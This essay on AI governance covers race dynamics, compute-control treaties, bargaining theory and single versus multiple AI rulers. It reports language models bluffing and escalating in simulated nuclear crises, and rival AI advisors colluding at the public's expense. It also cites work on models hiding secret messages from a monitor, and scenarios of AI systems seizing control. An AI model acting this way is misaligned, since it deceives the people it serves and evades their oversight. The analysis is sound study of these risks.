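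The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to take a risk, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The pattern did not hold for players who had just made an unsafe choice. The setbacks also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

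Longer games give people more ways to avoid a race, including treaties. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising between 2020 and 2024, and drew on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. Two teams usually played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies. Each turn, a team could take two policy actions of its own invention and divide its research effort among projects, in secret if it wished. A facilitator then announced the results. If a team finished a system powerful enough to transform society, a dice roll helped decide whether the system was safe.

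Companies almost always raced each other when all their research was public, which fits the 2013 model's finding about information. They told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it in private. Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. In almost every game, the facilitator offered a team about to release its most powerful system the chance to delay for safety, and no team took it. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and somebody commonly broke it in secret. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leading one.

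Some games went better, but good outcomes almost always required the rivals to coordinate. Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often helped. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also came to think that any agreement would often have to guarantee the autonomy of both democratic and undemocratic governments. Without that guarantee, each side feared that the winner's values would govern everyone. This counts in favour of national systems, provided each country believes the others will leave its system alone.

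The games are better at showing how a race might go wrong than how likely that is. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the study. They filled in reports on only 17 of the 43 sessions. The rules made technology advance faster than the facilitators expected it to in reality, and made problems pile up unless governments acted early. Most players were young, well-educated people from Europe and North America, so they were often guessing how Chinese leaders would behave. Real companies have sometimes held back a model over safety concerns, but no team in the games did so at the final stage.

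### Reasons to stay careful

A developer that wants to sell its system has a reason to make it safe. If Peru were choosing between two AI advisors, it would probably avoid one whose advice had recently ruined another country's harvest. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a LessWrong page that discusses the 2013 model, also suggests that teams might need to make their systems somewhat safe just to get them to work in the real world.

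The race model can include this effect. Suppose buyers' trust makes up for half the ground a country loses by taking precautions. For two hostile countries that know each other's capabilities, with µ at 1, the chance of disaster then falls from 67 to 42 per cent. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, it falls from 50 per cent to zero. However, buyers can only reward safety they can see. They would notice frequent wrong forecasts, but a system with a rare but disastrous flaw could work well for years. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether governments pay more for safer AI.

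Most countries are not racing to build the most advanced AI. Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute, describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else, while many poorer countries mainly want access to the technology. If 190 countries adapted their AI advisors from three base models, each built by a different developer, the race to build better models would have only three main competitors. Replacing the 190 advisors with one global advisor would not end that race if the three developers kept competing. But all 190 governments could still feel pressure to act on advice quickly.

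Even the leading countries may be wrong to think that racing serves them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that this view overstates the benefits of winning and overlooks that one country's racing makes its opponents more likely to race.

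Suppose a country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 if only the rival races. If the rival's choice doesn't depend on the country's, racing always scores higher. But suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the rival will race if the country does. Racing then scores 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2 on average. Holding back scores more than that if the rival is more than 60 per cent likely to hold back in response. The disagreement is therefore partly about how Beijing would respond to restraint by Washington, and vice versa. Restraint would be much easier if each government could check what the other was doing.

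### An international body with many off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS), an online proposal, would let governments check on each other and stop dangerous projects. Its members would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the world's most powerful AI chips in a few closely watched facilities. Nobody could do advanced AI research anywhere else. The organisation would develop safe systems there, and countries would run them for approved purposes. Each country's share of the computing power would eventually depend partly on its population and needs.

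If a country broke the rules, the organisation could cut off that country's access to the best models and later to computing power. Member states could also act without the organisation, which would protect them if someone took control of it. A minority of them, perhaps 30 per cent, could switch off chips remotely, and the most heavily armed could destroy a facility as a last resort.

The United States could block the plan by staying out, since it has more computing power than any other country and would have to give up control of most of it. China could do the same. The proposal suggests that France, Britain and other European countries start a smaller coalition and pressure the rest. As long as most of the chips were outside those countries, the coalition could switch off only a small share of them.

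The low threshold for switching off chips is also risky. In an organisation with 40 members, 12 could stop a dangerous project even if the other 28 wanted to protect it, but they could also stop a safe one and demand something in return for restarting it. A higher threshold would make such blackmail harder but would make a dangerous project easier to protect.

Better software could undermine the plan even if every government joined. If the computing power needed for the same result fell by 90% each year, work that takes 100,000 chips today would take 1,000 in two years, and 1,000 chips are much easier to hide. The proposal would respond by repeatedly lowering the limit on outside research, but inspectors would then have to watch more and more ordinary data centres.

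MSADS would also preserve less variety than its name suggests. Countries could use the organisation's models for different purposes, but the models would make many of the same mistakes. MSADS would limit the race largely by having one institution build the systems, so it would have some of the weaknesses of a single global system.

### Four institutions built around chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out a more gradual plan that relies on control of advanced chips. It has four parts:

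- National rules for the largest training runs. Developers would notify their government before training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, about five times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Over time they would also have to assess the risks, guard against theft, accept audits and pass independent tests before release.
- An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would set common standards, check that countries followed them and help spread the benefits of AI.
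- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their national rules.
- A joint project in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train the most advanced models together.

Countries could keep their own advisors under this plan, including those adapted from smaller models below the threshold. They would have a reason to accept inspection because they would otherwise lose access to the chips. Auditors could sometimes inspect a data centre without entering it, by sending coded questions to randomly chosen chips. A late response might mean the chip was being used for an undeclared training run. Belfield thinks enforcement could be easier than with nuclear technology because many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies.

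The plan has the least power over the United States and China, the countries that matter most to the race. The United States could refuse to join without losing its chips, because American companies design most of them. An import ban would hurt China less as its own chips improved. Chatham House argues that the United States sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain its industry, and that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Audits that revealed only whether a chip was in use might partly meet China's objection, but someone would still have to test the models.

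Belfield acknowledges that the case for the plan would be much weaker if progress stopped depending on ever larger training runs, or if developers could spread a run across many sites. Belfield also expects the plan's institutions to take years or decades to develop, and the race might be over by then. The IAEA began with limited inspections in the late 1950s and built up its powers over decades.

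These rules would also do little to protect human review, because they cover how developers build and release a model, not whether ministers read its advice before acting on it. MSADS comes closer, since its organisation would monitor how countries used the systems, but many governments would object to outsiders seeing what their cabinets ask.

### What governments have agreed so far

Chatham House doubts that governments will agree on binding limits before a crisis. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, but it cannot override its members, and its search for consensus tends to weaken agreements. The European Union has binding rules, but few countries outside it have copied them. Smaller countries that depend on American or Chinese technology are reluctant to press for strict rules because they worry about losing access to it.

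The United States and China have since started to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange is due by November. Neither government seems to have accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

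On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Since it binds neither the US government nor any Chinese company, it gives China little reason to slow down.

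An incident channel could still help if it made the two governments less hostile. In the race model, reducing hostility (e) from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent when two countries know each other's capabilities, though a reduction that large would take much more than a channel.

The two governments could also start with a narrower agreement than a limit on development, such as a minimum review time before either acts on AI advice about trade. In the wheat example, a three-day wait would save each country $10 million, and each could check whether the other had waited by comparing the dates of the harvest report and the purchase. The same rule would not suit a cyberattack, because waiting three days to respond could do more damage than a mistaken response.

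## Conflict between systems with opposed goals

Two governments could take as long as they liked over every recommendation and still end up in conflict, because their AI systems might be working towards opposed goals. This can happen in three ways:

- The publics want incompatible things. Mexican and Texan farmers both want the same 100 million cubic metres of water.
- The publics could agree, but each system serves only its own side. Both countries would gain if Texans bought the water for $50 million. But the Mexican advisor holds out for $58 million and the American one refuses to go above $45 million, so there is no sale.
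- A system has aims its public never chose. A developer might train an advisor to protect its government contract, and the advisor might then recommend a tough line because toughness wins votes.

Better alignment would remove goals that nobody chose, but it would not reduce either public's demand for water. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI agents can serve their users faithfully and still come into conflict if those users' interests diverge. If their mandates gave some weight to foreigners' interests, the two advisors would bargain less hard over the price. When the publics themselves want incompatible things, somebody has to give something up, and the two sides can either bargain over it or fight.

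### Why countries fight when a deal would be cheaper

War is expensive for both sides, so both would do better to agree beforehand on whatever the war would have settled. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them. He treats war as a costly lottery. Suppose countries A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B. On average, A gets p − c_A from a war and B gets 1 − p − c_B. Both therefore prefer a deal that gives A a share x if

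p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If p, A's chance of winning, is 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1 of the prize's value, any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize is better for both than war. The range is as wide as the two costs combined, so such a split always exists if war is costly, the prize can be divided and neither side is risk-seeking.

Disagreement about the odds can prevent that deal. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it demands a share of at least 0.7. If B puts A's chance at 0.5, it offers at most 0.6. No split satisfies both, because the gap between their estimates (0.3) is larger than their combined losses from fighting (0.2).

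The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, strikes and tariff wars. Mexico and the United States are very unlikely to go to war over the Rio Grande, but they reached their 2025 deal on its water only after the United States threatened tariffs that would have hurt both countries.

Fearon considers three explanations for why rational governments fail to reach a deal that both would prefer: they have secrets and reasons to lie about them, they cannot trust each other's promises, or what they are disputing cannot be divided. AI advisors could make each problem better or worse.

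### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon argues that disagreement about the odds of winning does not by itself explain war. There is only one true probability, and two rational governments with the same information should agree on it, so they could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. But each has private information about its own forces, and each can get a better deal by exaggerating its strength.

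AI advisors might at least reduce honest disagreement. Two advisors adapted from the same base model would probably draw similar conclusions from the same facts, while military analysts in different countries can draw different ones. The two sides could avoid war even if their advisors made the same mistake. If both advisors put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.6, any split that gives A between 0.7 and 0.9 would look better to both sides than war, although B would give up more than it needs to.

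It would be more dangerous if both advisors flattered their own countries. Suppose each overstates its country's chances by 0.15, so A is told that its chance is 0.75 and B is told that A's chance is 0.45. A then demands at least 0.65, but B offers at most 0.55.

Secrets are harder to deal with than honest disagreement, because even a perfect advisor may recommend risking a war. Suppose B knows that A's chance of winning is either 0.6 or 0.8, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that it is 0.8. An offer of 0.7 satisfies A in either case and leaves B with 0.3. If B offers only 0.5, a weak A accepts and B keeps 0.5, but a strong A fights and B ends up with 0.1 on average. The low offer is worth

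0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4

to B, so its advisor should recommend it, although it leads to war a quarter of the time. A strong A cannot prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak A would announce the same thing. As Hammond and colleagues explain, such failures come from the incentives of the two sides and not from a lack of ability, so more capable AI may not prevent them.

AI could help if it let governments prove specific facts without revealing all their secrets. Hammond and colleagues discuss work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on agents that disclose private information only if they are guaranteed not to end up worse off for doing so. Software may be better suited to this than people because others can inspect its code and it can erase what it has learned. Two governments could give their military secrets to a jointly inspected system that reported only one side's chance of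 winning a war and then deleted the data. They would still need a way to check that the data were genuine and complete, since a government planning a surprise attack would have a strong reason to leave out its plans.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Sometimes both governments can see a good deal and still fight, because one of them would later have a reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Suppose A and B dispute a resource worth 1 a year for ten years. A war would settle who gets it for good and would cost each side 1. A's chance of winning is 0.6 this year but will be 0.9 from next year, because its military AI is improving faster than B's. If they fight now, on average

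A gets 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

B gets 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3

Both would be better off if A let B have 40 per cent of the resource every year, which would give A 6 and B 4. But once A is stronger, keeping that promise for the remaining nine years is worth 5.4 to A, while a war is worth 0.9 × 9 − 1 = 7.1. B can foresee this. Even if A handed over the entire first year's supply, B could expect at most 9 − 7.1 = 1.9 afterwards, for a total of 2.9, so B does slightly better by attacking now.

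Historians call this a preventive war. Fearon stresses that the shift in power alone does not cause the war, since a promise that A could not break would keep the peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same mechanism underlies both preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks, in which a country strikes because it fears losing the advantage of striking first.

Rapid progress in AI could create many such shifts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's account to advanced AI and concludes that secrets and especially commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The size of the risk depends on what the AI does. An advisor that improves Mexico's reservoir forecasts is unlikely to alarm the Pentagon, but a system that designs weapons or finds flaws in a rival's missile defences might.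 In the example, B's advisor would recommend war even if it served B's public perfectly and A had no hostile plans.

AI might also make promises easier to keep. A could give control of the resource to an AI ruler that delivered B's 40 per cent every year and that A's own government could not override. Hammond and colleagues warn that the same ability is useful for threats. A country could programme a system to retaliate automatically unless its rival gave in, and a false alarm could then start a war that nobody wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz found in recent survey experiments that threats to use nuclear weapons may be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people have less control over the system.

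*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a hypothetical conflict in which leaders show toughness during negotiations by programming red lines into fleets of drones. One violation triggers an automatic counterattack, which crosses a deeper red line on the other side, and leaders who try to stop the exchange look weak to their voters. The scenario illustrates why an irreversible commitment is dangerous when it rests on a mistake, but it gives no reason to think this outcome is likely.

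AI advisors cannot make binding commitments, since ministers are free to reject their advice. If voters choose the system, they may also replace it at the next election with one that has a different mandate. Making a system easy to correct therefore makes its promises less valuable to other countries. Governments already have this problem, and treaties that bind their successors only partly solve it.

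### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide. Two princes cannot both be king, and two religions may each claim the whole of a holy site. Fearon finds indivisibility the least convincing of the three explanations for war, because governments can usually add something else to the bargain, such as the money the United States paid for Louisiana and Alaska. Lotteries can also help, and Mafia families have avoided wars by using them to share out construction contracts. But the Franco-Prussian War began with a dispute over the Spanish throne, and nobody seems to have proposed alternating the two candidates. Fearon thinks domestic politics, rather than the nature of the throne, ruled this out.

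AI advisors could help a great deal by searching through thousands of possible deals that combine water with tariffs, visas or electricity, and finding one that both governments prefer to a dispute. They would help less where voters regard any such deal as a betrayal.

Powell argues that indivisible prizes are another commitment problem. Instead of fighting, A and B could hold a lottery that A had a 60 per cent chance of winning. The lottery would be worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from a war. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, and a war would still be worth 0.3 to it. An AI could run the lottery fairly, but it could not make B accept the result.

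### Language models in simulated wars

Fearon's model describes rational governments, and AI systems may not behave like them. In an early test in 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight imaginary nations. All five models they tried escalated conflicts, and arms races developed even from neutral starting conditions. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models in both studies are now several generations old.

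*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) pitted GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself. One side led a technologically superior power and the other a power with a larger conventional army, both loosely based on the Cold War. Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally an "accident" replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

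In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases occurred when the accident rule escalated less extreme nuclear choices by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering, even when it was losing badly. When one side took a nuclear step, including a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

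The models also bluffed much as Fearon's account would predict. They did what they had announced about 70 per cent of the time. When the stakes were low, Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84 per cent of cases. Once the conflict approached or crossed the nuclear threshold, when its opponent most needed to know the truth, in 60 to 70 per cent of cases it acted more aggressively than it had announced.

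GPT-5.2 behaved very differently depending on whether the game had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games that had no deadline, because it held back while its opponents escalated. It won six of the eight games with a deadline, sometimes by escalating suddenly after its earlier restraint had led opponents to predict more of it. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have thought it much more cautious than it was. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

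Results also depended on which models faced each other. Three pairs played the same scenario, about the credibility of an alliance:

| Players | Most extreme step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 16 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Tactical nuclear strikes | 19 turns |
| GPT-5.2 and a copy of itself | Nuclear alerts and posturing | 40 turns |

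Two countries may not be safer if they both use the same model. In one scenario, two copies of Claude escalated so fast that the game ended in seven turns. Some decision theorists argue that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should instead cooperate, since the copy will probably make the same choice.

The rules of the game probably explain part of the aggression. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Fighting destroyed both sides' forces, but heavy losses did not make a victory count for less. In Fearon's model, this pushes the harm that each side weighs against going to war towards zero, and with it the range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting. The game also could not end with a treaty dividing the territory. Some scenarios included text that encouraged aggression, such as a warning to a rising power that its opportunity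 might not come again.

Twenty-one games are too few for precise percentages, and no people played under the same rules for comparison. Payne's results are good evidence that these models could bluff, misjudge each other and use nuclear weapons to try to win, but weak evidence of how often an AI advisor would recommend war to a government that wanted to avoid one. A useful next experiment would penalize war, allow treaties and have the models advise human leaders instead of replacing them.

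### How AI agents cooperate and bargain

Most disputes between national systems would be about money, water or rules, not nuclear weapons. Hammond and colleagues distinguish three ways groups of AI agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but act in incompatible ways. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

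Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one to pull over to the right, as American drivers do, and the other to pull over to the left, following an Indian convention. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. National AI advisors could fail in the same way during an epidemic if each had learned a different procedure for closing a shared border, even though both countries wanted to stop the disease. Miscoordination should be the easiest of the three failures to prevent, because nobody gains from it and the systems can agree on a procedure in advance.

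The evidence on conflict is less encouraging. Piatti and colleagues (2024) gave 15 language models shared resources to manage, including a fishing lake and a common pasture. Even the most advanced models prevented collapse in only 54 per cent of cases. Fu and colleagues (2023) found that repeated play and self-criticism made models bargain more aggressively in a simple negotiation game.

Models from different companies may also behave differently. In 2025, Payne and Alloui-Cros collected nearly 32,000 decisions from repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited opponents that cooperated, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when doing so greatly lowered their scores. If two countries relied on such models to negotiate, the country with the more cooperative model might get a worse deal for reasons unrelated to its needs or strength. Its government could reduce this risk by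 testing candidate models in negotiations against a wide range of opponents.

These are small games with old models, so they provide little evidence of how well current models would negotiate a treaty. AI might be better at it than diplomats. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems could search for compromises, monitor agreements and act as mediators. But they add that governments may adopt AI to gain an advantage over their rivals, and an AI advisor chosen for that purpose may not look very hard for a compromise.

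### Collusion between rival advisors

Advisors can also cooperate in ways that harm other people. In 2017, German petrol stations began to adopt algorithms that set prices. Profit margins rose by 9 per cent at adopting stations that had competitors, and by 28 per cent at those in markets with only two stations. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high together.

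Rival national advisors might still share an interest in looking good. Suppose the Mexican and American advisors both face re-election next year. An honest plan for the river would cost each country $10 million now. A second plan would cost nothing until after both elections, then $25 million each. If both advisors recommended the second plan, each would look successful and each public would lose an extra $15 million. The two governments might take the agreement between rival systems as a sign that the advice was sound.

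An advisor whose only aim was to serve its public's interests would have no reason to do this. The danger comes from aims the public never chose. It would be greater if one company had built both advisors, since the company could profit from keeping both in use.

Auditors could read every message between the advisors and still miss secret coordination. Motwani and colleagues (2024) asked language models to hide secret messages in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Success rates rose significantly when the sender and receiver had background knowledge that the watcher lacked. Two advisors adapted from the same base model might share such knowledge. An independent system could rephrase each message before passing it on, which would destroy some hidden signals but perhaps not all. The advisors might also coordinate without messages,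 as pricing algorithms can when they learn to keep prices high by reacting to each other's prices.

Banning contact between advisors would be a poor solution because it would also stop them from working out treaties. Checking the results seems better. If independent systems that lost the last election kept publishing their own river plans, analysts in both countries could ask why the official plan was more expensive.

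### Whether a deal could create a global system

Even an honest deal between national systems might take decisions away from the people those systems serve. If the systems are only advisors, however, the deal is an ordinary treaty that governments still have to sign and parliaments may have to approve, and voters can elect a government that will withdraw from it.

AI rulers could go much further. Hibbard suggested that competing systems might negotiate a common scoring rule for outcomes. If every national ruler used that rule for all important decisions, they would behave like one global system. Mexicans could still vote to replace their own ruler, but the vote would change very little if the other rulers punished any country whose new ruler rejected the rule. A worldwide deal that the rulers enforced in this way would be a singleton under Bostrom's definition, created without a public vote.

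Such a deal would probably also favour the stronger side. In Fearon's model, the split depends on each side's chance of winning a war, not on its population. Suppose A has 10 million people and B has 90 million, but A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. If they agree to give A 60 per cent of the prize, each person in A gets 13.5 times as much as each person in B. A global system that weighted everyone equally would give A's people 10 per cent. The people of B might therefore prefer an elected global system to a deal between national ones, and A's government would have strong reason to block it.

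To prevent a global system from forming by accident, countries could require a public vote before a national ruler accepts any lasting limit on its successors, and could give every agreement an end date. Both rules would make promises less reliable, so a country that wants to reassure a worried neighbour might have to accept some loss of control.

### Fighting for control of a global system

Supporters of a global system might reply that it would end these conflicts. Fearon's account gives them a good argument, at least for a global ruler. No authority above countries can punish them for using force, whereas a government can usually prevent its citizens from settling disputes by force. In the ten-year example, a global ruler could guarantee B its 40 per cent every year, so B would have no reason to attack. The ruler could also require both sides to reveal their secrets.

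But A and B would then have a reason to fight over who controls the ruler. Someone has to set its priorities, approve its updates and decide how much each country's interests count. Whoever controlled those decisions could win every later dispute over rivers, taxes and borders, so A and B would have much more at stake than in a dispute over one river.

A larger prize can make peace more fragile. Suppose a war between A and B would do 10 units of damage to each side, and A would win with probability 0.6. If they dispute a river worth 100 units, both would prefer a deal that gives A between 50% and 70% of its value to a war. If they dispute a global system worth 1,000 units, that range shrinks to between 59% and 61%. They could still find a deal over the river if their estimates of A's chances differed by up to 20 percentage points, but over the global system the limit is 2 points. A war for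 control of the world would no doubt do more damage than a war over a river, but the range still narrows if the damage grows more slowly than the prize.

Control of the system also brings back the commitment problem. The winners could promise to treat the losers fairly and later change the settings, so the losers might prefer to fight while they still had the means. Countries have had this problem for centuries. Most armed conflicts since the Second World War have taken place within countries, often over who would control the government.

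Critch and Tsimerman offer two invented examples. In one, two AI systems seize the internet and many of the world's robots and announce that they are in charge. A large minority of people accept them as the new government and fight a world war against those who do not. In the other, robotics companies become strong enough to defend themselves, and fighting between them and several governments grows into a "global civil war". The examples don't show how likely such a war is, but they do show that the sides need not be countries.

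Governments would have less reason to fight for control of a global system that only gave advice, because they could ignore it. They would probably still compete to influence its data and mandate, but more by lobbying than by force. If they trusted it, it could remove one cause of war by giving both sides the same estimate of their odds of winning, but it could not enforce one side's promise to the other.

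A global system with narrow powers might come closer to combining the advantages of both arrangements. If it could decide only how to divide one river, controlling the system would be worth no more than the river, and the range of acceptable deals would stay wide. Requiring broad agreement to change its settings would further lower the value of capturing it. But a system strong enough to enforce its decisions about one river on an unwilling government could probably enforce other decisions too.

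## Concentration of power in one system, and whether several would stay several

A system strong enough to enforce one decision on every government might also be too strong for anyone to remove. The case against a single AI ruler starts from that danger:

1. The system might be misaligned, or a small group might capture it.
2. No outside power would be strong enough to correct it.
3. Nobody could leave, because it would govern everywhere.
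4. Therefore one mistake, or one coup, could become permanent.

The argument applies to a global advisor only if governments come to depend on it too heavily to ignore it. The first premise is equally true of national systems, so the argument depends on the second and third.

Suppose a good national system has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of turning into a tyranny, and people have a 10 per cent chance each year of ending a tyranny. In the long run, they live under one about 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose a global system has only a 0.1 per cent chance each year of turning into a tyranny, but nobody can correct it if it does. The chance that it has become a tyranny reaches 5 per cent after about 50 years and 39 per cent after 500. The global system is therefore safer for people alive today, but much more dangerous for their distant descendants.

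### Kant, Caplan and the outside world

Immanuel Kant preferred separate states to a world monarchy, even though he thought independent states live in a condition of war unless a federation restrains them. In the *First Supplement* to his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then fall into anarchy. He hoped that peace would come instead from a balance between competing states, and that trade would give them a reason to keep the peace.

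Kant expected a world despotism to collapse eventually, because a distant ruler cannot make the laws work everywhere. An AI ruler might be able to apply the same rules in every village and watch the officials who carried them out, so its despotism might never collapse.

In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why the worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Military defeat ended Nazi Germany. Stalin and Mao both died in power, and their successors relaxed the system. Caplan thinks the new leaders did so mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. He doesn't think bad results forced them to, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

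A regime can cut itself off from such comparisons, as North Korea has, but then it learns little from abroad and falls behind its rivals. A totalitarian world state would have no better-run country for its leaders to envy, and no rival could overtake it however badly it stagnated. Caplan concluded on Econlib (2005) that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession, and the great political danger is movement towards world government. He was writing about human rulers, but an AI ruler of the whole world could combine both dangers, because it would not die and its developers could copy its priorities exactly into its replacement.

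This argument has little history behind it. Caplan himself treats the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically a single case, since each country's fall helped bring about the next. On Econlib in 2008, he estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he admits that this involves guesswork.

Caplan's account also shows why having several systems is not enough. Ordinary dictatorships, whose rulers want to keep power but not to remake their people, have lasted well beside free countries, because exposure to the outside world demoralises their elites only mildly. A few totalitarian states could also be stable together, as in George Orwell's *1984*, because none of their leaders would see anything better abroad. The protection comes from having at least one free and successful country to compare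 with, which three AI rulers that each served a dictator would not provide.

The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* supports the third premise, arguing that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet" by moving away. Few people emigrate even now, but those who do include dissidents, who can keep criticising their government from abroad. Under a world government, they would have nowhere safe to publish.

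### Checks inside one system

Kant's essay also offers a partial reply. He argued that even a "race of devils" could organise a state if they were intelligent and their constitution set their selfish aims against each other. The designers of a global system could apply the same principle by having one part propose decisions, a second check them against the law and a third control the budget, each with access only to what it needed. seL4, the small core of an operating system, already limits access in this way. Each component can use only the memory and tools that it has explicit permission to use, so an attacker who breaks into one does not automatically control the rest.

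Suppose each of three internal checks misses 10 per cent of attempts to abuse the system. If they fail independently, only 0.1 per cent of attempts get past all three. But if developers built all three from one base model, and half of each check's failures come from a shared flaw, about 5 per cent do. Internal checks would therefore need separately built systems, and probably people too.

In *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the United States has thrived for 250 years because of checks and balances, not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. He concludes that no party, including the AI itself, should have a monopoly on intelligence. By that standard, separate departments inside one global system would not be enough, because a single system would still do nearly all the thinking.

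Two readers of Caplan's 2005 post on Econlib disagreed about how long such checks would last. One thought balanced institutions would hamper a would-be dictator, who would also have no external enemy, the usual excuse for seizing emergency powers. The other pointed out that governments already disregard their constitutions, and would do so more readily if their subjects could not leave. Neither could test his view, because there has never been a world government.

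Another reply is to give the system a fixed term, which works only if somebody can enforce the end of it. Suppose a global system starts with a tenth as much power as everyone else combined, and its power relative to theirs doubles each year. It would overtake them after about 3.3 years, so a five-year term would end too late. Governments would have to keep enough soldiers, computing power and trained officials outside the system to manage without it, and pay for them every year, even while the system appeared to work well.

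A third reply is that national systems can entrench tyranny at home. Nord and colleagues estimate that 74 per cent of people already live in autocracies, and an AI ruler could solve the succession problem for each of those governments separately. If 100 countries of equal population each had a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, on average a fifth of humanity would live under permanent tyranny. The average would be the same under a global ruler with a 20 per cent chance of becoming a permanent tyrant. National systems do better on this measure only if free countries make tyrannies elsewhere rarer or shorter. Caplan's history suggests they do, but his cases all come from a time when dictators needed the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and clerks. A government that used AI for those jobs might care less about whether its officials still believed in it.

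### How the first AGI project could become a world government

Nobody may ever choose to create a global ruler. In its January 2026 note on AGI, Forethought argues that the first project to build it might turn into a de facto world government. The argument has four steps:

1. Alignment works, so the AI does what its makers intend, and the project's governing board has the final say over what that is.
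2. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and the project soon has systems far more capable than any human.
3. This gives it a decisive strategic advantage. It might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a similar system.
4. Unless others check it quickly, the project decides what happens to the world. It could hand power back, but that would be its own choice.

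The second and third steps require progress to be fast, last a long time and happen almost entirely inside the project. If the project depended on foreign chip factories, for example, the governments of those countries could slow it down. Forethought does not claim to know whether these conditions will hold. It also describes a future in which progress hits bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

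Who builds AGI affects who can stop the builder from ruling the world. A private company is the least likely to rule it, because its own government can monitor the company and take it over. A government project has no such authority above it, but other countries could threaten war or withhold parts essential for making chips until the government shared the model. A coalition of governments would be harder to stop from outside, since it would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain.

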